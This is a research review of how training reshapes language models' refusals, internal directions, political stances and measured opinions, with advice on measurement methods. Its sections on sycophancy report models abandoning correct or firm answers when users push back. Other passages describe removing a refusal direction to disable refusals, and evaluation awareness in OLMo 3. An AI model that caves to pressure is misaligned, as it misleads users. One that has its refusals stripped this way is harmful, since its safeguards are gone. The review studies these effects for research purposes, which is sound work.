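Training can also strengthen a tendency the model already has. Base models refuse some harmful requests before developers turn them into assistants, though many people had assumed they didn't. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48 per cent on average and the chat models 90 per cent. Both refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests.

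To compare the mechanisms, the researchers averaged a model's internal states over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues had shown that the resulting "refusal direction" controls refusal in chat models. Adding it to the base models' states raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 per cent. Removing it from the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 almost eliminated refusals. In these two models, chat training seems to have reinforced an existing mechanism.

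The results differed for the third model, LLaMA 1, whose training text predates the release of ChatGPT. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while the chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing. In the chat version, removing the direction found in the chat model stopped refusals, but removing the one found in the base model did not. Chat training had apparently added a different refusal mechanism.

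Commenters on the post pointed out that "base model" may be a misleading label for newer systems. Gemma 2's developers had filtered its initial training text for unsafe content, and Qwen 2, the successor to one of the tested models, was trained partly on text written by earlier Qwen models. A base model's existing refusal mechanism may therefore come from the output of other assistants. But one of the researchers tested Pythia, an older model with well-documented training data, and it refused 13 per cent of the harmful requests.

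*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) reports that the direction for truth is very similar in base and post-trained models, while the direction for refusal differs and transfers less well. This may be compatible with the results for Qwen and Gemma, since Kissane and colleagues tested directions mainly by inserting them into base models. A base model can respond to the chat model's refusal direction even if its own refusal direction has little effect on the chat model.

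Training can also concentrate a mechanism in fewer layers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied how OLMo 3 represents being under evaluation across its training stages. When the researchers pushed the model's internal states towards that representation, the layers that responded most were scattered in the base model. After supervised fine-tuning, only a few layers responded, and these stayed much the same in later stages.

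### Reversing a denial of consciousness

Developers usually train assistants to deny being conscious. Chua and colleagues reversed this denial by further training, but researchers can also reverse it without changing the weights. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) altered the internal states of three small assistants from the Llama and Gemma families. One condition removed the refusal direction. Another added a "consciousness vector", the direction along which a model agrees more strongly that it is conscious.

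On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' average rating of their own consciousness rose from 2.31 to 4.61 when the researchers removed the refusal direction and to 7.17 when they added the vector. The models' ratings of how much other things have minds also rose.

| What the models rated | Unaltered | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
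| Other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | not given |

The models also expressed more belief in God and the supernatural. Both interventions brought their answers to 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, closer to the public's. For example, on a scale from −1 to 1, the unaltered models leaned strongly against belief in life after death (−0.73), while the models with the added vector leaned towards it (+0.53), as people do (+0.61). Scores on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs did not change significantly.

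Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses a broad set of beliefs about minds along with the claim to be conscious. I think the ratings support this less well than the survey answers do. With the vector added, the models rated the minds of chatbots, other technology and humans almost equally, at about 7, while people give technology less than 2. The vector may partly push ratings towards a high number, whatever the question. Removing a direction from a finished assistant also only approximates a model without safety training, so the base models might have given different ratings.

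Safety training may cover up earlier tendencies, but it also changes the model's internal representations. Kim and colleagues compared directions in these representations in the base and trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Two directions at 90 degrees are independent, and at wider angles, moving along one means moving partly against the other. During training, the angle between the directions for safety and for attributing minds grew from 100 to 110 degrees, and the angle between safety and consciousness grew from 94 to 100. The direction for reasoning about other people's beliefs stayed at 86 degrees to safety. These changes are modest, but they mean that training did more than add a denial at the last step.

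A network can also carry a state that its replies don't mention. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an experiment that added a pattern associated with pain to a model's internal states. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable where the answer forms. Yet only one way of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, and the excess was 2.2 percentage points. With further training, the model could learn to name the state without error, so the missing step was turning the state into a report.

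### What an intervention changes

If researchers alter a model's internal states and its answer changes, they may have changed the information it works from, or only pushed it towards a particular output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a way to distinguish the two. The researchers trained models to update a written state step by step according to fixed rules. They then altered the internal representation of one state, without changing the visible text, and varied the next operation.

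In an invented example, the text gives a value of 3, the researchers change the model's internal value to 5, and the next step is either to add 2 to the value or to double it. A model that used the altered value would answer 7 or 10, but if the change only pushed the model towards one output, it would give the same number both times. The models in the study used the altered value. The researchers warn that other interventions that change behaviour may not work this way.

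The equivalent test for the car model is to alter its internal states and check whether its answers on banning cars and on allowing them move in opposite directions.

### Neurons that carry political stance

Some studies have found internal changes that extend well beyond the trained question. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four Llama and Qwen models, each on left-leaning or right-leaning written answers about one of six topics, such as crime or immigration. They then recorded the activity of each neuron (a single unit of the network) while the copies wrote their replies. They classed neurons whose activity differed strongly between the left-trained and right-trained copies on all six topics as "general political neurons", which made up about 4 per cent of the total. They classed neurons that differed strongly on only some topics as topic-specific.

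The researchers then replaced the activity of these neurons in the untuned model with values from a right-trained copy while the model wrote answers. Replacing the general neurons moved its answers to the right on all the topics, while replacing the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on the matching topic. Part of the new stance therefore lies in neuron activity that the rest of the untuned model can use without training.

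Zhang and colleagues also froze the general neurons' weights during training. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the typical shift on the five untrained topics from 0.63 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 (most left-wing) to 1 (most right-wing). Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce it. The researchers report a reduction of about 20 per cent, which matches the difference of 0.21 between the two scores, but the shift fell by a third of its original size. The remaining two thirds must have come from changes elsewhere in the network.

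Either a mixture of speakers or a general political setting could produce these results. Most of the neurons were in the top layers, close to the output, so some may control political vocabulary more than views. The test prompts also instructed the model to write from a political leaning without naming one, which is different from asking for its default position. The training answers were short paragraphs rather than bare yes-or-no choices.

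### False facts and the line between true and false

Slocum and colleagues' probes mostly classified implanted claims as true. Training on a false claim can also affect how a network represents unrelated truths. In a small experiment with Llama-3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, a researcher used synthetic documents to implant one of three false claims, such as that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. The researcher then applied a truth probe to 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China".

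Before training, the probe gave true statements an average probability of 0.90 in the larger model and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. After training on the claim about mathematics, the averages were 0.70 and 0.03, so the gap fell to 0.67. The gap shrank for all three claims in both models, even when the researcher trained a new probe on the altered model. A linear probe could no longer separate true statements from false ones as cleanly.

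Any large shift in subject or style might narrow the gap, whether or not the training text is false. Two sets of neutral or truthful conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but ordinary mathematics texts reduced it to 0.75, nearly as much as the false claims did on average. The effect on related beliefs depended on the model. Training on false baking instructions raised the probe's estimate for related statements by 0.27 in the smaller model but barely changed it in the larger one, even though the estimate for the false claim itself rose by 0.38 there.

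### A matching test for opinions

Holding an opinion on a contested question is different from judging who wrote a text or whether a statement is true, because a contested question has no correct answers to use as labels for training a probe. A researcher could train a probe on essays for and against a ban, but it would detect which side a text takes. A model needs that information to understand even essays it disagrees with, so finding it would not show the model's own opinion.

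The line between representation and readout may also be less clear for opinions. The untuned car model might represent the arguments for and against a ban equally well and favour neither until it has to answer. Its stance would then exist only in the readout, so training that changed the readout consistently across questions and tasks would change that stance.

A matching test could use Yes copies, No copies and copies trained on unrelated yes-or-no questions, as in the test on congestion charges. Researchers would give each copy a neutral description of a city centre, followed by a task. They might ask whether the city should ban cars, whether it should allow them, or how to redesign a particular street. Because the description comes first, the copy's internal states while reading it can't depend on the task.

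The researchers would then insert a Yes copy's states for the description into the untuned model. If the untuned model now supported the ban, opposed allowing cars and gave cars less space on the street, training would have changed how the network represents the city. If only the states for the question had an effect, and they produced a Yes to both questions, the copy would have learned to say Yes. States from the No copies should shift the answers in the opposite direction, and states from the unrelated copies should shift them in neither direction. The test would also need to cover many contested questions, because a result for car bans alone could depend on what the model learned about traffic.

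## How to measure a model's stance

Whether researchers swap a model's internal states or just ask it a question, they have to turn its output into a score of how strongly it supports, say, a car ban. That score depends on the format of the question, the order of the options and the rule for scoring replies. Fine-tuning can change how each of these affects the score, so a different score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's stance has changed.

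### Scoring the first token

The cheapest method compares the probabilities of the permitted answers at the first token. If the permitted answers are A and B, the score for A is

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Dividing A's probability by the total for A and B is called normalising, and it can hide a refusal. Suppose one model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.20, while another gives them 0.03 and 0.01. Both score 0.75, but the second model begins 96 per cent of its replies differently, perhaps by declining to answer. A researcher should therefore report the total probability of the permitted answers beside the score.

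The first token also may not match the rest of the reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token scores badly misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models, and warns against relying on them for sensitive topics, where models are likely to refuse. In *Look at the Text* (2024), one version of Gemma scored 30.2 per cent on a general-knowledge test when graded on its first tokens and 50.8 per cent when graded on its written answers, but a Mistral model scored about 53 per cent either way.

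Those models are old, and a strict format can prevent most of the mismatch. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) asked for a single letter and placed "Answer:" immediately before the model's reply. The first-token score matched the letter the model then wrote at least 98.5 per cent of the time, except in two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. Their questions were factual, and a model might decline to answer the car question more often, so the researcher should read a sample of full replies before relying on the first token.

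Commercial interfaces limit this method further. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's interface showed probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens, and Gemini's showed none. Some interfaces also round the values. With GPT-4.1, the gaps between log-probabilities have come in steps of 1/16, and one step moves a probability from 0.500 to about 0.516. A smaller effect on a single question could disappear or look larger than it is. Researchers can instead generate many replies and count the answers, but even with 1,000 replies, a proportion near one half has a standard error of about 0.016.

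### Order and wording

Models often favour an option because of its position. In an invented example, a model gives "agree" a normalised score of 0.70 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, for an average of 0.55. A researcher who tried only the first order would report a lean of 0.20 above an even split, but 0.15 of that comes from position and only 0.05 from the content of the question.

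A researcher should report the gap between the scores for the two orders of the answer options, as well as their average. A model that always picks the first option scores 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so it averages 0.5, the same as a model that is evenly divided in both orders.

Averaging probabilities works less well when they are close to 0 or 1, as they often are after fine-tuning. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, averaging the log-odds removes it exactly. For scores of 0.70 and 0.40, the two methods give almost the same result, but for scores of 0.99 and 0.50, averaging the probabilities gives 0.745 and averaging the log-odds gives 0.91. Researchers should choose a method before seeing the results.

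The size of the order effect varies widely. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) measured how often models kept their choice between two Chilean policy proposals when the proposals swapped places. Qwen3-32B's stability was only 0.689. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the options moved a summary score only from 0.570 to 0.584.

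A model's answers can still depend on the order of the answer scale after it is fine-tuned on opinions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared OpinionGPT, which uses adapters trained on the opinions of different groups, with a model prompted to speak for those groups. Under both methods, reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute this to the small underlying model and now reverse the scale for half of their samples.

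A stable average can hide many changes on individual questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a fine-tuned model on questions with an "unknown" option, placing that option in each of three positions. Using one fixed order would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8 per cent of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when only the option's position changed.

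Internal measurements need the same check. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) examined models that had read two conflicting documents. Its internal measure was negative when the answer followed the document that came first and positive when it followed the one that came second. Swapping the documents did not change this pattern, so the measure reflected position at least as much as content.

For a model trained to say "Yes", a preference for that word is a bigger concern than the order of the options. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this preference by asking models whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model's probabilities of "Yes" to these two questions add up to one, so the bias is

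P(Yes to "wrong") + P(Yes to "acceptable") − 1.

The contradictory car model described earlier answered Yes to banning cars with probability 0.99 and Yes to allowing them with probability 0.9. Its bias is 0.89, and its support for the ban, averaged over both questions, is (0.99 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.545. Most of its apparent support for a ban therefore comes from a tendency to answer Yes. Huang and Zhang caution that averaging cancels the bias only where both probabilities can still move, and a probability of 0.99 can hardly rise.

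### Multiple choice and free text

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied how a question's format changes a model's apparent politics. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. When they listed the options without requiring a choice, even the most compliant of ten models didn't choose one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 such replies, 95 stressed that the model couldn't hold or express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

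Earlier researchers usually instructed models to pick an answer. Röttger and colleagues object that if a model takes a side only when forced, its answer is weak evidence of its default position.

They also asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each statement. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in its own writing. The Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model went from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

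This one-way pattern suggests that the models' answering habits affected the results. The models may have agreed too readily in multiple choice, a tendency called acquiescence bias. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives this as one reason to check agree-or-disagree questions against free text. But the models may also have disagreed too readily in writing, since human readers classed 79 per cent of a sample of written replies as disagreement. Testing each statement along with its opposite, in both formats, would help separate these habits from political views.

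The two formats can also give different results because the model commits to a multiple-choice answer at the first token, whereas in an essay it can set out the considerations first and reach a conclusion that depends on them. Multiple choice also excludes "it depends". Suppose 60 per cent of a model's free replies about the car ban take no side. If the researcher forces a choice, the model has to answer Yes or No in those cases too, and training could change which one it picks without changing its essays.

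Newer models' measured stances still depend on the question format. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports notable differences between models' ratings and their open-ended answers, and these differences vary by model and language. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reviews earlier studies with conflicting findings on the direction of the format's effect. Some found that a forced choice weakens a model's apparent leanings, while others found that free text strengthens or barely changes them.

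Huang and Zhang used free replies, yes-or-no questions and lettered options to measure how much eleven frontier models changed their moral verdicts when a user pushed back. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the models ranked similarly across formats, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.93. When the user merely disputed the answer, the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.63. Formats that agree on one measure therefore may not agree on another.

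To learn how a model will affect its users, a researcher should test it on the kind of writing those users request. Lim and Röttger (2026) built 36,000 realistic prompts that ask models to write about 60 political issues. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) used neutrally worded opposites, such as public and market-driven healthcare, and had the model generate 30 statements for each prompt. A comparable pair for the car model would ask for statements about putting pedestrians before drivers and statements about putting drivers before pedestrians.

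Researchers then have to score the model's replies. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. They first tested it on 200 replies that two of them had labelled, and it matched their labels at least 99 per cent of the time. A study of a fine-tuned model should repeat this check on that model's own replies, because training may have made them shorter or stranger than the ones the classifier handled well.

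### Stated positions and actions

A model's answers and its actions can change by different amounts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a stated belief as a model's answer to a direct question, such as endorsing veganism, and behaviour as the action it chooses in a task, such as booking a vegan restaurant. They tested models before and after the models debated moral dilemmas and safety with another model, or read documents or did online research about politics.

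| Model and activity | Stated positions that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

A conversation can change a model's answers without changing its weights, so a researcher who asks a fine-tuned model fifty questions in one conversation may be measuring the effect of the earlier questions as well as the training. She should start a new conversation for each question and give every model the same context. Starting a new conversation removes any change that came only from an earlier debate and leaves any change that training caused.

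A model's answers and actions need to be measured separately because they can change by different amounts. In debate, GPT-5's answers changed more than its actions, while Claude's changed less than its actions. In conversations of two to ten rounds, stated positions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

To measure behaviour in more detail, the researcher could offer the car model pairs of street plans that differ in air quality, trade, access and cost. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used this design for choices between drugs, policies and software. They fitted an equation to each model's choices:

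log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄.

Each d measures how much better option A is on one attribute, and each b measures how much that attribute affects the choice. The term b₀ captures any preference for the label A. The fitted equations predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. But the attribute the models named as most important matched the equation's only 61.0 per cent of the time.

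For the car model, the researcher could fit the equation before and after training. If air quality influenced the choice of plan more after training, then training would have changed how the model makes decisions about streets, regardless of the reasons it gave.

### Firm answers and objections

Researchers often test whether a model believes something by arguing with it, as Slocum and colleagues did to measure belief depth. Yao and colleagues show that the share of answers that change is hard to interpret because it depends on two quantities, which they call the gap and the push. The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the answer a user suggests. The push is how much the suggestion reduces this gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

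The untuned car model answers No with probability 0.8 and Yes with probability 0.2, a log-odds gap of 1.39. A user's remark that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards Yes reverses its answer. After training, the model answers Yes with probability 0.99, a gap of about 4.6, so even a remark that shifts the log-odds by 3 towards No would not reverse its answer. The trained model looks harder to sway, although the remark affected it twice as much. Longer training widens the gap, so the number of reversals partly measures how long training lasted.

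Yao and colleagues took measurements of this kind on 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. They looked at factual multiple-choice questions the model had answered correctly. Post-training made these answers much firmer but also made the models more likely to give them up in conversation.

The paper's results only partly support its conclusion that how often a model gives up an answer is unrelated to how firmly the model holds it. When a user objected "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", all the post-trained models gave up their firmest answers less often than their least firm ones. The released assistants usually gave up more than 50 per cent of the least firm fifth of their answers, and between 6 and 52 per cent of the firmest fifth. Firmness mattered much less when the user named a different answer. OLMo 2 then switched on all of its firmest answers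 and the Llama and Mistral assistants on nearly all of theirs, but Qwen 2.5 switched on only about a quarter.

Huang and Zhang found a clear effect of firmness in newer models and on moral questions. They asked each model about 240 situations, 21 times each, to see where its answers were divided. An opposing opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on the most divided situations than on those where all 21 answers agreed. But Claude Sonnet 5 still changed 17.5 per cent more of its unanimous verdicts when given an opposing opinion than without one.

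Each of their tests had a control in which the user asked for the answer again without pushing back. A model may change its answer even then, so they count only the changes beyond the rate in the control. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.1, while a mild challenge moved GPT-5 mini by 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 21.7. Testing only one type of pushback would therefore be misleading about which model is easier to move.

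Whether a model keeps its Yes under pressure is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of whether it holds that opinion. Comparing the trained model's Yes fairly with the untuned model's No requires answers with similar gaps. Each model should also generate its own first answer, since some models recognise text that someone else has written for them.

### How far apart two sets of replies are

A researcher can sort free-text replies by meaning and compare how often each kind occurs. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* to check whether training models to add phrases such as "it is likely" to their answers had also changed the answers themselves.

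The researchers took 20 replies to each question from the original model and 20 from the trained one. A language model grouped all 40 by meaning, ignoring phrases about certainty. The researchers then compared the share of each model's replies that fell into each group. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the models have no answers in common.

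In an invented example, the untuned car model's explanations for Yes mention fumes 50 per cent of the time, noise 30 per cent and safety 20 per cent. After training, the figures are 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The distance between the two sets of figures is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2.

With few replies, chance alone can produce a distance of this size. Two samples of 20 replies each from the untuned model would differ by about 0.17 on average, while two samples of 500 would differ by about 0.03. So a measured distance of 0.2 is weak evidence of a change if each sample has 20 replies, but strong evidence if each has 500.

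To allow for this, Eikema and colleagues compared two samples of the original model's replies with each other. They also measured how much a different prompt changed the replies without any training. The trained models' answers stayed close to the original's, and one version of the training changed them less than the new prompt did. The researchers sampled 20 replies per question, so they could still have missed small changes on any one question.

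The same comparison would work for explanations of a car ban, except that it should also count differences in confidence. Eikema and colleagues deliberately treated "possibly Oscar" and "certainly Oscar" as the same answer, but a test of opinions should treat "perhaps there is a case for a ban" and "cars must go" as different.

### Comparisons for a fine-tuning study

The untuned model is the baseline and should take exactly the same test as the trained one. The developer also needs to test the copy trained to answer No. In the earlier example, support for congestion charges was 26 per cent in the untuned model, 50 per cent in the Yes copy and 15 per cent in the No copy. Training on opposite answers accounts for the 35-point difference between the copies. Their average is 32.5 per cent, which is 6.5 points above the untuned model, and that rise has nothing to do with which answer they learned.

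The neutral copy, trained on unrelated yes-or-no questions, can help explain the shared rise. If it also supports the charges about 32 per cent of the time, the yes-or-no format is a likely cause. Neutral data can have its own effects, as the balanced economics answers did in Graham and colleagues' experiment, so a second neutral set on another subject is worth adding.

The developer should also try several prompts that make the untuned model support the ban. She should compare prompted and fine-tuned models that support it equally strongly, as in the test proposed for the economics answers.

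Several copies of each kind are needed, because training also depends on chance, such as the order of the examples. Suppose five Yes copies, trained with different random seeds, support congestion charges 50, 41, 55, 38 and 46 per cent of the time. Their average is 46 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 points. Ten thousand replies from the first copy would give a very precise figure for that copy, but would not show how much the copies differ.

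Finally, before training, the developer should set aside some wordings for testing. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements when asked for its opinion in ten nearly identical ways. If the training data contains many paraphrases of the car question, another paraphrase is an easy test, so the reserved questions should include types of wording absent from training, such as whether cars should be allowed, or which of two street plans is better.

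### What each result allows a researcher to claim

Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's opinions to the settings researchers have tested. The table applies this advice to the car model, assuming that each change appears in several training runs, is larger than the change in the neutral copies, and goes in opposite directions in the Yes and No copies. No row implies another. For example, a model can choose different street plans without its essays changing.

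| Where the change appears | What the researcher can claim | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the trained wording | Training changed the answer to this question in this form | Whether the model's position on car bans changed at all |
| In paraphrases, including questions about allowing cars | The model's default answer on car bans changed | Whether the change extends beyond short answers |
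| In free text | The model now tends to support a ban when it writes about the subject | Whether its reasons for a ban are new or only more frequent |
| In answers to related questions | Training changed a wider set of positions | Whether the cause is a different persona, a general political leaning or reasoning from the new position |
| In behaviour | Training changed the choices the model makes in the tasks tested | Whether the model can correctly report what drives those choices |
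| Under instruction to take the other side | If the model still argues well against a ban, training changed its default and left the opposing view available. If it no longer does, training reduced its steerability | After a failure, whether the model lost the opposing view or only stopped using it when asked |
| In internal states | If a probe's reading changed, training changed what the probe detects. If transplanting the states also changes answers and actions consistently, training changed information that the model uses | Whether that information is the model's own position or its representation of a position it can describe |
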